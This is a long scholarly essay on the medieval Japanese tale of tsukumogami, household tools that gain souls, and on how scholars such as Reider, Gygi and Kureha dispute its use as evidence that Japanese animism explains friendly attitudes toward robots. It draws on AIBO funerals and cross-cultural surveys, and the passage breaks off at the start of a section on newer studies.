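# Tsukumogami: Japanese tools that gain souls, and their use in debates about the moral status of robots

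## The medieval story of tools that gain souls

Tsukumogami are household tools and containers that, in a medieval Japanese story, receive souls after about a hundred years and become specters. The story survives in illustrated handscrolls under several titles, usually *Tsukumogami ki*, which Noriko Reider, a scholar of Japanese literature, translates as the Record of Tool Specters. In this comic tale with a sectarian purpose, discarded household goods turn murderous, lose a fight with Buddhist guardian spirits, convert, and become Buddhas.

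Writers on robots cite the tale because it looks like old evidence that Japanese people see life in manufactured things. In *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi (2025) remarks with distrust that current debates often treat the scroll as "evidence" of Japanese animism. Animism is the attribution of souls, life or spirits to things that others regard as inanimate. Writers usually tie Japanese animism to the kami, the deities or spirits of Shinto worship. Some go on to ask whether machines have moral status, which means that they matter morally for their own sake and can be wronged.

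Most of these discussions need only the scroll's opening lines, which give the hundred-year rule. Reider (2009), in *Animating Objects*, complains that scholars constantly cite the tale for its definition of tsukumogami but pay too little attention to the rest. The rest is worth reading because most of it is about something other than tools coming to life.

### The plot

Reider (2009), in *Tsukumogami ki 付喪神記 (The Record of Tool Specters)*, gives the full text of the story in English. The story begins by citing *Miscellaneous Records of Yin and Yang*, a work that is not otherwise known and that the story's author may have invented. According to this work, containers, tools and instruments receive souls after a hundred years and trick people. Households therefore throw out their old things before each New Year, in a cleaning called susuharai ("sweeping soot"), so that none of them reach that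 age.

The plot begins with one such cleaning in the 960s. Discarded tools from in and around the capital, now Kyoto, gather to complain that they served their households faithfully for a long time, but "[i]nstead of getting the reward that is our due, we are abandoned" and left in the alleys for oxen and horses to kick. They want to become specters and take revenge. A Buddhist rosary named Ichiren Novice objects that being thrown away must be their karma and that they should answer hostility with benevolence. A club called Rough John beats him nearly to death for saying so.

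Professor Classical Chinese Literature, whom the illustrators show as a scroll, then tells the tools how to transform. On the lunar New Year's Eve, when yin and yang change places, they must empty themselves and leave their bodies to a creation god. The tools do this, and some become men and women, old or young, while others become demons, goblins, foxes or wolves.

The specters settle behind Mount Funaoka, northwest of the city, because living farther out would make it harder to get food, which for them means people and animals. Between raids they drink, dance, and write poetry in Japanese and Chinese. Much of this is parody. Reider thinks the author had in mind Shuten Dōji, the man-eating demon chief of another medieval tale. Unlike the tool specters, who will get a second chance, he is destroyed by the emperor's warriors. In the oldest surviving scroll, one specter recites a famous poem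 about how peaceful hearts would be in spring without cherry blossoms, but says "humans" instead of "cherry blossoms."

Soon one specter points out that they have never worshipped the god who gave them their forms, which makes them no better than trees and rocks. So they build a shrine to the Great Shape-Shifting God, appoint a priest's headgear as priest and some bells as shrine maidens, and hold a festival. Their night procession runs into the Prince Regent's party. The regent's attendants faint or fall off their horses, but the regent glares back, and his amulet, inscribed with a Buddhist incantation, shoots out flames and scatters the specters.

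The emperor has the bishop who wrote out the incantation perform a great rite. Armed "divine boys", guardians of the Buddhist teaching, appear in a light above the palace, fly to the specters' den and overwhelm them with flaming wheels. The boys offer to spare the specters' lives if they give up evil, stop harming humans and revere Buddhism. The terrified specters accept.

They look for a teacher and remember Ichiren, who has become a hermit in the mountains. The club is especially sorry for beating him. Ichiren tells the club not to be, because the beating drove him to leave the world and the club is therefore his mentor. He shaves their heads and instructs them. When they ask for the fastest way to Buddhahood, he recommends Shingon, the school of esoteric Buddhism that the monk Kūkai (774–835) founded in Japan. Shingon teaches that a person can become a Buddha in this very body. Ichiren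 does so at the age of 108. The others separate, practise alone in the mountains, and become Buddhas too.

### Two accounts of how a tool comes alive

The tale explains the tools' souls twice, and the explanations do not sit well together.

In the story, tools transform through a combination of their age and a god's power. The opening citation mentions only the hundred years, and the professor's lecture mentions only the creation god and the turn of the calendar. The narrator joins the two explanations when the tools transform. The tools had lived meritoriously for more than a hundred years, the god had the power to transform, and "no sooner did the two forces combine" than the tools were vengeful specters. The professor's reasoning comes from Chinese cosmology. In the beginning there was chaos, and humans, grasses and trees had no form. Yin-yang energy gives things temporary shapes, so inanimate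 things can also gain souls if they catch the right moment. On this account, a tool acquires its soul late in its life and partly from outside.

The epilogue gives a different theory, directed against the exoteric schools, the Buddhist schools that do not share Shingon's secret teachings. According to the narrator, their scholars believe that deities and demons fill every street and house, and that old tools turn into specters when these beings possess them. The scholars ask, "how could inanimate objects have souls?" The narrator answers with the letter A, the first sound of the Sanskrit alphabet, which in Shingon stands for the uncreated substance of the universe. That nature is inherent in animate and inanimate things alike and never runs out, so a tool does not need to "borrow the nature of others" to become itself. As Gygi explains the doctrine, matter is an emanation of the Buddha's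 body and is already alive, so nobody has to believe in separate spirits that enter it.

If the epilogue is right, the tools seem to need neither the creation god nor the hundred years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile by saying that the god changed only the tools' shapes and not their nature, because the professor promises souls and the tools receive them in the opening citation. It seems more likely that the author took an entertaining premise from one place and a doctrine from another and did not worry much about whether they fit together. The epilogue's account also applies to everything, so it gives a hundred-year-old kettle nothing that a new kettle or a pebble lacks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the epilogue to argue for the moral status of particular objects.

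The story draws on a Buddhist doctrine about nonsentient beings (hijō), a category that covers plants, land and man-made objects. Several Japanese schools taught that plants could become Buddhas. The narrator boasts that two rival schools, Tendai and Kegon, teach only this, while Shingon alone teaches that plants and other nonsentient beings reach Buddhahood by arousing the desire for enlightenment and performing religious practices. The boast is probably unfair, since Fabio Rambelli, a historian of Japanese Buddhism whom Reider quotes, finds that "plants" in premodern doctrinal writing usually stood for the whole nonsentient realm, including things people make. Reider also quotes Jacqueline Stone, who traces the idea to arguments over whether Buddhahood is universal rather than to a response to nature. Gygi points out that Buddhist schools in China had discussed it too. This counts against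 reading the doctrine as native Japanese animism expressed in Buddhist terms.

The narrator draws the strange conclusion that if animate beings can attain Buddhahood by awakening and training, nonsentient ones can do so all the more. Reider draws the opposite lesson, that if even trivial and malevolent objects can attain it, people surely can. Reider's version makes better sense as a sermon to a human audience. The tools are also hardly nonsentient by the time they attain Buddhahood, since they have already talked, killed, felt remorse and taken vows. A pun partly connects objects with sentient beings. The word for a container, *ki*, sounds the same as a Shingon term for a sentient being, and a "great container" (*taiki*) is also a person of great talent, so the converted vessels can hold the whole of the teaching.

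### Date, name and older tales

The earliest firm date for the tsukumogami scrolls comes from the diary of Sanjōnishi Sanetaka, who wrote on the tenth day of the ninth month of 1485 that he had seen a two-part set in the study hall of the Imperial Palace. Nobody knows which version he saw. The oldest surviving scrolls, a pair at the temple Sōfukuji in Gifu Prefecture, date from the sixteenth century. The other known manuscripts are later, several of them from the Edo period (1603–1868).

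Reider sorts the manuscripts into two types. The Sōfukuji manuscript lacks the shrine, the festival procession and the encounter with the regent, which all the others have. Scholars disagree about whether someone cut these scenes or added them. A comic poetry contest held in 1508, which Reider cites for another purpose, seems relevant. The judge remarked that extremely old objects receive souls and turn into specters, and mentioned a regent, Fujiwara no Saneyori, who met specters on his way to the palace. An older chronicle tells a similar story about Saneyori's brother, so the judge apparently had in mind a version of the scroll that included the regent.

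Gygi calls the tale a fourteenth-century scroll, while Reider says only that it belongs to the Muromachi period (1336–1573). The diary gives only a latest date, 1485, which fits a fourteenth-century or a fifteenth-century origin equally well.

The name is a pun that predates the tale. In the *Tales of Ise*, a classic of court literature from around the tenth century, a man writes a poem about an old woman who is in love with him and describes her hair as *tsukumogami*, "a year short of a hundred". *Tsukumo* suggests ninety-nine, and *kami* here means hair. The phrase also hints at the hair's color, because removing the single stroke that means "one" (一) from the top of the character for "hundred" (百) leaves the character for "white" (白). Written with a different character, *kami* means a deity, and the scroll's title uses that character in a combination that literally reads something like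 "joined mourning deity". The scroll's opening passage borrows the poem's phrase to explain the year-end cleaning. The "kami" in tsukumogami therefore probably began as white hair, and the name is poor evidence that anyone ranked old tools among the deities of Shinto.

Stories of uncanny objects also go back further. Two appear in *Konjaku monogatari shū*, a collection of tales from about 1120. In one, a copper decanter appears as a man three feet tall. A diviner judges it harmless, and the narrator concludes that an object's spirit can take human shape. In the other, a small oil pot kills a sick girl. An evil spirit has possessed the pot, or taken its form, to get into her house, and Lillehoj (1995), in *Transfiguration*, a study of demon scrolls, stresses that the pot is not an old utensil turned vengeful. Neither tale contains the hundred-year rule or a grudge about being thrown away,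 but together they contain both sides of the quarrel in the later epilogue, since the decanter has its own spirit while the oil pot is used by another.

### Did medieval people believe it?

Reider thinks people already held this belief, and that the author, a Shingon priest or someone close to the school, used it to introduce the school's doctrine of objects, which was too difficult for most people. Reider traces the belief's origins through several sources besides the two *Konjaku* tales. A medieval commentary on the *Tales of Ise* applies the word tsukumogami to wolves, foxes and raccoon dogs that have lived more than a hundred years and can change shape to harm people. A picture scroll from about the fourteenth century shows spirits of disease, two of which look like a furry basin and a furry bowl. Court purification rites moved people's impurities into pots and other objects, which officials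 then threw away at the river.

This evidence is suggestive, but none of it directly shows that people believed tools could gain souls. The commentary is about animals, and the basin and bowl are deities of illness. The folklorist Komatsu Kazuhiko supposes that people before modern times also believed in tsukumogami of tools. Reider agrees, but regrets that he gives no concrete examples of objects called by that name. Lillehoj infers from the sixteenth-century scrolls that the belief was already widespread in late medieval Japan, but paintings of tsukumogami show that people enjoyed looking at them, not necessarily that they believed in them.

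Gygi argues that the scrolls spread the belief around the country more than they expressed an indigenous one. Itinerant monks known as *etoki hōshi* explained pictures to audiences, sometimes accompanied by a lute player, and nuns did the same with handscrolls in the private quarters of upper-class women. People who could not read could still see the pots with faces and hear their complaints. More broadly, Gygi proposes treating animation as a practice, in which things come to seem alive through what people do with them and belief comes last, if at all. The account explains how a learned joke could become common knowledge, but it is partly conjecture. Gygi says only that it is "not implausible" that this particular tale reached a broad public through performance.

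Reider and Gygi differ over how much of the belief existed before the Record of Tool Specters, but their positions are closer than they look. Reider accepts that the tale shaped later belief as well as drawing on it, and the judge's remark in 1508 is the best evidence of that. Gygi allows that the tale gave form to "vague beliefs in apparitions".

Kagawa Masanobu, a folklorist and museum curator, appears to think there was no existing belief in tools that became monsters. Nippon.com's profile *Kagawa Masanobu* presents him as Japan's first accredited professor of yōkai, the monsters and strange beings of Japanese folklore. YOKAI.JP's *Tsukumogami (Classical Depiction)* lists among its sources a 2024 article of his titled, in translation, "There Were No 'Tsukumogami': On the Absence of 'Utensil Monsters' in Japan". If the title is meant literally, it contradicts Reider's view that the story's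 author relied on an existing belief.

The older sources show that people told stories before 1485 in which spirits lived in objects or took them over. Among the sources Reider and Gygi discuss, none from before the scroll contains the idea that ordinary tools gain souls by growing old. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the tale records what medieval Japanese people in general believed.

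### Discarding things, and paying for their funerals

The narrator never condemns throwing things away, although popular retellings often give the story the moral that people should not waste things. As Reider observes, he defends the custom, saying that people think it began as the extravagance of the rich when its real purpose is to prevent calamity. According to the Sōfukuji text, whoever puts away old things at the year's end and uses new ones in the New Year will even live for several thousand years without illness. Gygi allows that the story works at a basic level as a tale about thrift, and the tools' complaint about ingratitude invites sympathy. But the complaint comes from the tools, not the narrator, and they go on to commit mass murder and repent of it.

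In the Japanese opening, people do the year-end cleaning to ward off misfortune. Reider prints the key sentence, and its verb is negative (*awaji*, "so as not to meet with"). In Lillehoj's English version, however, people suffer misfortune *because of* the cleaning, and the specters are angry at the extravagance of wealthy families, which would bring back the moral about thrift. Gygi notices the irony that the precaution causes the disaster in this story. A reader can fairly take that as mockery of the custom, but it falls short of a lesson in looking after one's tools. The story also lacks the modern idea that a tool becomes a kindly guardian if its owner cherishes it.

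Rambelli explains the author's motives in more worldly terms. The Muromachi economy was producing more goods, and households could replace things more casually than before. In a passage Reider quotes, Rambelli argues that the tale was meant to "reduce the effects of commodification" by adding a ritual to the disposal of worn-out objects. This was the memorial service (kuyō), a usually Buddhist rite held for the dead and also for used-up things. New services of this kind gave temples a role in everyday buying and discarding. They also earned priests a fee, and Reider suspects that money was a considerable incentive for producing the text. On this reading, the author wanted people to keep throwing things out but to pay a priest to hold a service for them.

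This account of who stood to gain is persuasive, but it remains an interpretation. In the version Reider translates, nobody holds a memorial service for a tool, and defeat followed by conversion pacifies the specters. Memorial services for tools have lasted, and Lillehoj describes people in the late twentieth century taking old needles and combs to designated temples to have them laid to rest.

In the cheap comic books of the eighteenth century, many of the specters are little helpers to humans and bear no grudge. The literary scholar Adam Kabat therefore doubts whether they should be called tsukumogami. By then, according to Kagawa's *江戸の三大改革と妖怪文化* ("The Three Great Reforms of Edo and Yōkai Culture"), townspeople no longer saw monsters in general as real, and monsters had become characters in picture books, board games and playing cards.

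## The claim that animism explains Japanese attitudes to robots

The idea that Japanese people see souls in machines is much younger than the Record of Tool Specters. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traces it to 1973, when the anthropologist Umesao Tadao told an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto that animism was still alive in Japan. Umesao said that development was taking over the countryside where the gods used to dwell, but that the gods had begun to dwell in buildings, machines and tools as well. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw decorations on cars and bicycles and setting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

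Another anthropologist, Okuno Takuji, seems to have coined the word "techno-animism" in a 1983 essay, and later wrote a book about it. The word now means an attitude, said to be typical of Japan, of seeing souls in machines and treating them as friends. The souls Okuno describes are closer to the life or mind of an animal than to the gods Umesao described. According to Okuno, East Asians under Buddhist influence once talked with the animals and plants around them, and young people who have lost that natural world now relate to cars, phones and robots in the same way. He says Western Europeans do not, because Christianity taught them to set humans above other creatures and machines.

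Others saw Shinto as the source of Japanese attitudes to robots. In *The Culture of Anima* (1985), published by the carmaker Mazda, the historian of science Yoshida Mitsukuni argued that everything in nature has a soul and that things made from natural materials therefore have one too. In this account, a tool's soul comes alive when somebody first uses it. Kitano's article *‘Rinri’* (2006), named after the Japanese word for ethics, builds on Yoshida's idea and ties the spirit even more closely to the user. People in premodern Japan often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, and Kitano thinks that a robot likewise has an identity only while its owner is using it. Kitano warns against confusing this spirit with the independent robot minds of Western science fiction.

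The idea spread abroad largely through *Millennial Monsters* (2006), the anthropologist Anne Allison's study of Japanese toys and cartoons. Allison writes of an "animist unconscious" that draws on folklore and religion, including Buddhism, but mostly describes a sensibility in popular culture in which spirits, robots and animals share one world. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson makes a much stronger claim and credits Shinto alone. *Robot Companions* (Gygi 2018) quotes at length a 2010 passage in which Robertson describes kami as vital energies present in everything and concludes that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". In 2014, Robertson wrote that there is "no ontological pressure" to distinguish the animate from the inanimate, a line that Gygi's later article also disputes.

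The best-known popular version of the claim is Joi Ito's 2018 essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, written when he was director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito writes that in Shinto, spirits live in everything, "including rocks, tools, homes, and even empty spaces". He had heard the argument in the late 1980s at a Honda Foundation meeting, from a professor whose name he no longer remembers. The professor contrasted the Luddites, who smashed automated looms, with a Japanese factory robot that had a name and wore a cap. Ito himself suggests that Westerners fear robots partly because slave-owning societies feared revolt. He also calls Shinto the official national religion of Japan, which it has not been since 1945.

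These writers share a vocabulary but disagree about what a soul is. It may be a god, an animal-like mind, a vital energy, or something that a tool has only in its owner's hands. The choice of religion also affects which people we should expect to be friendly to robots. If Okuno is right about Buddhism, we should expect Koreans and Chinese people to share the attitude, but if Robertson is right about Shinto, we have no reason to expect this.

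Kureha divides the position into three claims. The observation is that Japanese people have a more animistic and friendly attitude to artifacts than Westerners. The explanation is that this difference comes from traditional, especially religious, views of nature and animals. The evaluation is that the Japanese attitude is better suited to a society with robots. Someone can accept the observation but reject the explanation, which is the claim that depends on the old stories.

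### Souls without friendship

The tool specters kill and eat people, which makes them an awkward precedent for friendly robots. Kureha uses them to separate two attitudes that Okuno treats as a pair. Attribution is ascribing a soul, mind or life to an artifact, and affinity is being well disposed to it. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad treats it as a living thing but is not being friendly to it. A tradition of ensouled tools could just as well have led people to fear their machines.

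Kureha also notes that Umesao, Okuno and Kitano present souls in artifacts as a recent extension of souls in nature, although stories of tools with souls are medieval or older. Kureha guesses that these three, who built the theory, overlooked tsukumogami because they were so intent on linking animism to a Japanese tradition of living in harmony with nature. Later writers would cite tsukumogami as the best evidence for the theory.

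The objection shows that attributing souls to objects is not enough to produce affinity for them, but doing so might still help alongside other influences, such as friendly robots in comics. Defenders of the theory therefore need another factor to explain the affinity. For Okuno, that factor is the supposed harmony with nature.

Historians have challenged this idea. Kureha cites Hōjō Katsutaka, who argues that people in Japan have cleared forest since prehistory and that treeless landscapes were widespread until modern times, especially from the late sixteenth century through the Edo period. Hōjō attributes much of the familiar image of lush green villages to cedar plantations and rural depopulation after the Second World War, which made people forget the bare hills. Conrad Totman, in a standard history of Japanese forestry, identifies two major crises of overlogging before industrialization.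 Forests survived the second because the shogunate and the villages, for practical reasons, restricted felling and planted trees.

The religious evidence also suggests that people can believe in spirits in nature without living in easy harmony with them. Nakamura Ikuo, a scholar of religion, studied memorial services for whales, which people often cite as proof of harmony with animals, and concluded that the services came from awe and fear. Gygi retells a story from an eighth-century gazetteer in which a man named Matachi wants to turn a reed plain into rice fields, but horned snakes, which are kami, block his way. He drives them off with a spear, plants a stick at the foot of the mountain to mark the border, and promises to worship them forever if they stay above it and do not strike back.

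This history is stronger evidence against affinity than against attribution. People can believe that a tree has a spirit and still cut it down, so bare hills are weak evidence of what anyone believed. But Okuno's explanation depends on a friendly attitude to nature that could later transfer to machines, and the historical work Kureha collects shows little sign of one.

The long continuity of Shinto belief that Robertson's version requires is also doubtful. Very little is known about early Shinto. Gygi traces the picture of a gentle, egalitarian nature religion to a group of public intellectuals active from the 1970s to the 1990s, among them Umehara Takeshi, who claimed that this religion went back to the Jōmon period, thousands of years before writing. The scholar of religion Inken Prohl examined their work and thought it "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system one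 could usefully call animistic.

A smaller piece of evidence seems stronger to me because it concerns actual robots. In the early 1980s, many Japanese factories consecrated their new industrial robots in ceremonies. Robert Geraci, who himself attributes Japanese friendliness to robots to Shinto, reports that the factories dropped the ceremonies as robots became common and the novelty wore off. If workers had held a settled belief that machines are sacred, they would have had as much reason to consecrate the later robots as the first ones.

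### An image with sponsors

Kureha cites studies by Wagner (2009) and Kovacic (2018) which found that the Japanese government, industry and universities advertised the special place of robots in Japanese culture in the hope of increasing demand for them. The anthropologist Kubo Akinori found that postwar roboticists used animist imagery to describe their own work. One of them, Nakano Eiji, told Kubo that Japan is a forest culture in which people tend to think that things have souls, and called this the main reason for their affinity with robots.

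The image of the Japanese that robots are used to convey has also changed to suit its users. Gygi recalls that foreign commentators in the 1980s used the industrial robot as a metaphor for the Japanese, whom they portrayed as rule-bound and mechanical. Thirty years later, foreign writers and Japanese officials were using the humanoid robot to portray them as friendly animists. Gygi connects the newer image with immigration policy, since a country supposedly at ease with robot nurses needs fewer nurses from the Philippines.

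Roboticists' statements about Japanese culture are weak evidence that animism explains Japanese attitudes to robots. An engineer who says that Japanese people accept robots because of Shinto may be repeating what the industry was already saying before he or she joined it. Companies and governments sometimes advertise things that are true, so the explanation could still be correct.

Job security may also explain why Japanese workers accepted factory robots calmly. Ito's professor credited religion, but Kureha cites a pioneer of Japanese robotics who gives lifetime employment as one of the reasons. Workers whose jobs are safe can more easily welcome a robot, even giving it a name and a cap. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other, but job security would matter to workers of any religion.

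### Animation as practice

The word "animism" is part of the problem. E. B. Tylor, one of the founders of anthropology, introduced it in 1871 to describe "primitive religion" as a belief in spiritual beings, which implied that people who see life in objects are making a mistake that civilized people have outgrown. Jolyon Thomas, a scholar of Japanese religion, calls this the pejorative use of the term and distinguishes it from two later uses, which Gygi summarizes. The recuperative use keeps Tylor's contrast between primitive and civilized people but treats animism as the better view and a cure for alienation and environmental damage. The obscurantist use attributes to the Japanese a direct access to nature that is beyond the reach of rational criticism.

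Ito's essay is a clear case of the recuperative use because it recommends "primitive" belief systems (the quotation marks are Ito's) as a good place to start repairing the modern order. Kitano comes close to the obscurantist use by saying that Japanese people practice their belief in spirits "in an unvocal manner" and hardly speak of it. This may be true, but it is very hard to check whether people hold a belief they rarely mention.

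Gygi's alternative, animation as practice, covers two ways in which a thing can come to seem alive.

In docile animation, a tool obeys so well that it becomes part of its user. A calligrapher's brush or a swordsman's sword seems to have a life of its own, but that life comes from the person holding it, and the effect ends when they put it down. Students of the traditional arts greet their instruments at the start and end of training, which marks the change between these states. In recalcitrant animation, a thing seems alive because it resists. A car that won't start on a cold morning seems to be doing it on purpose, even to a driver who doesn't believe that it is. The tool specters show both kinds of animation, first serving their owners obediently for a century and then rebelling.

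Gygi's best examples of resistance come from Kubo's fieldwork among owners of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999. At one meeting of owners, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. Its owner ran to free it and blamed the dog's reckless personality, whereas a developer would have blamed a sensor that failed to register paper as an obstacle. Some AIBOs also failed to respond when people with certain voices asked them to shake hands, which looked like dislike. In both cases a malfunction made the robot seem more like somebody. Kubo adds that the owners found their AIBOs an "enigmatic existence" but did not attribute life itself to them.

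Gygi also argues from religious art. Priests bring a Buddhist statue to life with an eye-opening ceremony, after which worshippers treat it as the real presence of the Buddha, though nobody expects it to move. The priest Eikan is said to have stopped in astonishment in 1082 when a statue of Amida stepped down from its altar and joined him in walking around it. A culture that saw everything as already alive would not need the ceremony, and Eikan would have had less reason to be astonished.

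Animation as practice fits these cases better than a general belief in souls does. But cars break down everywhere, and the theory gives no obvious reason why Japanese people should be friendlier to robots than anyone else. Gygi answers that Japan has a long history of specific techniques for making objects seem alive, which could account for a difference if there is one. Almost anything a person does with an object could also count as a practice of animation, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory.

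### A funeral for 109 robot dogs

Journalists and scholars often cite the memorial services for AIBO as proof of techno-animism. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno 2021) describes one that White attended at a rural temple in spring 2018. The 109 robots sat in rows on a three-tiered altar in front of about fifty people. Ōi Bungen, a Nichiren Buddhist priest, chanted from the Lotus Sutra and moved along the rows with prayer beads to release the robots' spirits from their bodies. He then read a prayer he had written, and a small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra.

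The services began in 2015 because of a practical problem. Sony had stopped making AIBO in 2006 and later stopped repairing it, which distressed owners who thought of the dogs as family. A former Sony employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, set up a repair company called A-FUN, whose staff speak of "surgery" and take parts from "organ donors". Some owners had dogs beyond repair but could not bring themselves to give them up. Norimatsu had heard Ōi on local radio and asked him for a memorial service. A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners at the service. Once the priest has released the souls, the employees pack the bodies into boxes and take them away for parts.

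Ōi comes closer than anyone else in this story to holding the belief that techno-animists describe. In his prayer, he declares that "[t]here is no difference between inanimate and animate objects" and credits the Japanese with a special sensibility that can save civilization. But the rest of the prayer does not read much like ancient tradition. He discusses Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, dynamite and radium, and ends by addressing the spirit "seemingly within the machine", a phrase that in Japanese leaves open whether the machine has a spirit.

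Ōi's account of how he came to this view is more damaging to the explanation. His teachers had told him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature, but he says he never understood what they meant until he met AIBO and discovered it by feeling. The usual explanation is that belief in souls leads people to accept robots, but for Ōi it was closer to the reverse, because a robot convinced him of a doctrine he had already been taught. That doctrine is also Buddhist, which weakens versions of the explanation that credit Shinto.

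White and Katsuno write more about what owners did with their robot dogs than about what they said at the service. Owners dressed their AIBOs, took them to meet others, and often felt that theirs had its own personality or heart. Sony's engineers had encouraged this by programming four stages of growth, from infancy to adulthood, and a rule that AIBO should love its owner but sometimes say nasty things back. When the robots' bodies failed, owners added death as a fifth stage. Matsunaga, an early adopter of companion robots whom White and Katsuno interviewed separately, said he thinks his possessions have spirits "because I want to think so."

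A belief in souls does not seem necessary to explain any of this. Owners grew attached through years of living with a responsive machine, and the farewells came when they did because Sony had ended repairs. Japanese religion explains the form of the farewells. Priests have held memorial services for worn-out needles since at least the Edo period, so Japanese owners who could not bring themselves to throw a robot dog away had an existing rite to turn to, unlike owners in Ohio. The rite may also have made the grief more respectable, and perhaps deeper, though we cannot tell from White and Katsuno's fieldwork.

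The service is closer to Rambelli's worldly reading of the Record of Tool Specters, in which a ritual makes it easier to dispose of things, than to the text's theology. Nobody at Ōi's temple was trying to prevent revenge. Owners could part with their robots, the temple received donations, and A-FUN received spare parts, although both Ōi and Norimatsu firmly deny that money is the motive. White and Katsuno call the scene "admittedly marginal", and Ōi insists that no other priest does a service like his, so his views are not good evidence of Japanese attitudes in general.

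### The case for keeping the idea

Some defenders of techno-animism use the idea for purposes other than explaining Japanese attitudes. In *Techno-animism in Japan*, Jensen and Blok (2013) use it for what they call "theoretical experimentation". They start from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that machines and other nonhumans act in society along with people, and that modern thought wrongly divides the world into active subjects and passive objects. Jensen and Blok think Latour's own picture is too European and Catholic, so they turn to Shinto for another. They speak of "Shinto cosmograms", a cosmogram being a concrete object or arrangement that displays how a society thinks the world fits together. This lets them discuss how nonhumans can enchant and enable people without first asking what anyone believes. They also want to trace techno-animist thinking in both the West and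 the East, so it would be unfair to read them as saying that the Japanese are a different kind of people.

Gygi replies that the examples do not support the claim, and that techno-animism remains a belief about what other people believe. Several of the examples are Buddhist, including a memorial service that primatologists hold for their monkeys. Jensen and Blok present a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery in Shinto terms, but their source was a magazine article titled "The Buddhist Monk Machine". The people responsible for the robot told a reporter that it never forgets an anniversary and costs the customer nothing.

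I think Gygi has the better argument about the examples, but Jensen and Blok's philosophical proposal does not depend on them. A reader can find it useful to think of machines as participants in social life whether or not any priest or factory worker in Japan does. But Jensen and Blok cannot use Japan as an authority for a view they largely put together themselves.

Another worry about their approach is that fascination with lively objects can distract attention from the companies that make them lively. *Haptic Creatures* (Katsuno and White 2022) uses the term "capitalist-animism" for the way companies cultivate people's animistic feelings through consumer goods. Its history of virtual pets begins with the Tamagotchi, a digital creature that sulks or dies if its owner neglects it. Bandai sold 40 million, half of them outside Japan. Japan bought far more per head, which may reflect some cultural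 difference, but the sales elsewhere suggest that people don't need a background in Shinto to care for a virtual pet.

Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford thesis based on interviews with Japanese roboticists and robot owners, objects to critics who only debunk the animism explanation. The people Gray met still invoke Shinto and Buddhism, and Gray treats what they say as commitments that guide how they build robots and make room for them in cafés and shops. This is a reasonable way to study them, and it explains how a doubtful account of the past can still shape what people do, but it doesn't make that account any better supported. One interviewee, a retired man in Tokyo, lives with a furry companion robot called LOVOT and thinks Japanese people may be readier than others to accept a robot as family. Asked whether his own has a heart or soul, he said that he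 feels it, and added that it is a heart "created by the computer".

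## What surveys and experiments show about attitudes to robots

We need surveys and experiments that compare countries to learn how common the attitudes of Ōi and the LOVOT owner are, and whether they are more common in Japan than elsewhere. The results depend heavily on whether researchers ask about attribution or affinity.

### Who says that things have souls

Surveys on whether people attribute life or souls to things give the animism explanation some support. Kureha, who rejects the explanation overall, describes two of them. Yamagata (1999) asked students in Japan, Britain and Ireland whether both living and nonliving things have life or a soul, and the Japanese students agreed more often. Takahashi (2020) asked Japanese and American students whether a soul can dwell in a thing, and significantly more of the Japanese students said yes.

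Both surveys asked students about things in general, not robots. The questions may also mean different things in different languages. A Japanese student who says a doll has a *tamashii* may be claiming less than an Irish Catholic who says it has a soul. Yamagata also asked whether humans, animals and plants are all fellows of one kind. Kureha reported in a 2022 talk that more than 70 percent agreed, whatever their nationality or religion. This is a problem for Okuno's view that this sense of kinship sets East Asians apart.

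*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites three studies from 2017 and 2018 that suggest people in countries such as China and Japan are more likely to attribute minds to technology than people in the United States, Germany or Italy.

These are answers to explicit questions, but people's spontaneous tendency to see life in objects seems to be universal. Heider and Simmel (1944) found that people saw simple geometric shapes as living things because of how they moved. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people treat computers much as they treat other people. But Kureha remarks that nobody tries to feed the shapes, and many people who react to a robot as if it had a mind deny that it has one when asked directly.

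### Earlier surveys of who likes robots

The earlier surveys on affinity mostly went against the idea that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. Kureha collects four:

- Bartneck and colleagues (2007) ran an online survey in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Americans had the most positive attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers expected.
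- Nomura and colleagues (2008) compared students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. The Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots, while the Japanese had no strong image either way.
- MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared people at universities in Japan and the United States. The Japanese were more positive on a questionnaire, but an implicit association test showed no difference between the countries. This is a timed sorting task that estimates how closely people link two ideas by how quickly they can pair them.
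- Haring and colleagues (2014) found Japanese and European students about equally positive.

In *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係* ("The Relationship Between Awareness of AI Artifacts and Individual Psychological Attitudes"), Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022) report that the Japanese had the most negative scores in Bartneck's survey of 467 people. They also cite Nomura (2017), who compared 200 people in Britain and Japan and found the British more negative.

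MacDorman's study is the most interesting of these because its questionnaire and implicit test gave different results. On the implicit test, both groups linked robots with danger and humans with pleasantness. MacDorman's team considered one possible explanation, that people want to seem friendlier to robots than they are. If so, Kureha adds, Japanese society may simply put more pressure on people to like robots. That would fit the government and industry campaigns to present Japan as a robot-loving nation. But psychologists have questioned how well implicit tests measure attitudes, so the questionnaire result may be more reliable.

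The results on humanoid robots are mixed. Haring's team found that Japanese students preferred humanoids more strongly than Europeans did, and Nomura and colleagues (2015) found a similar difference between Japan and Britain. Kamide and Arai (2017), however, found that Americans felt more comfortable with humanoids than Japanese people did, and thought them more controllable and more capable. Kureha suggests that Christianity may make some Europeans uneasy about machines in human form. Even if that is true, it gives little support to the animism explanation, which predicts an affinity with artifacts of every shape.

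None of these surveys is strong evidence. Koga and colleagues looked at five such comparisons and found that the sample for each culture ranged from 20 to 400 people, with a median of 68. Few of the researchers had chosen their samples carefully.

### Newer studies of how people treat robots

Two larger studies do find that people in Japan treat machines better than Americans do. They measure people's views on how to treat robots, or their behavior toward an artificial agent, which are more relevant here than a general liking for robots.

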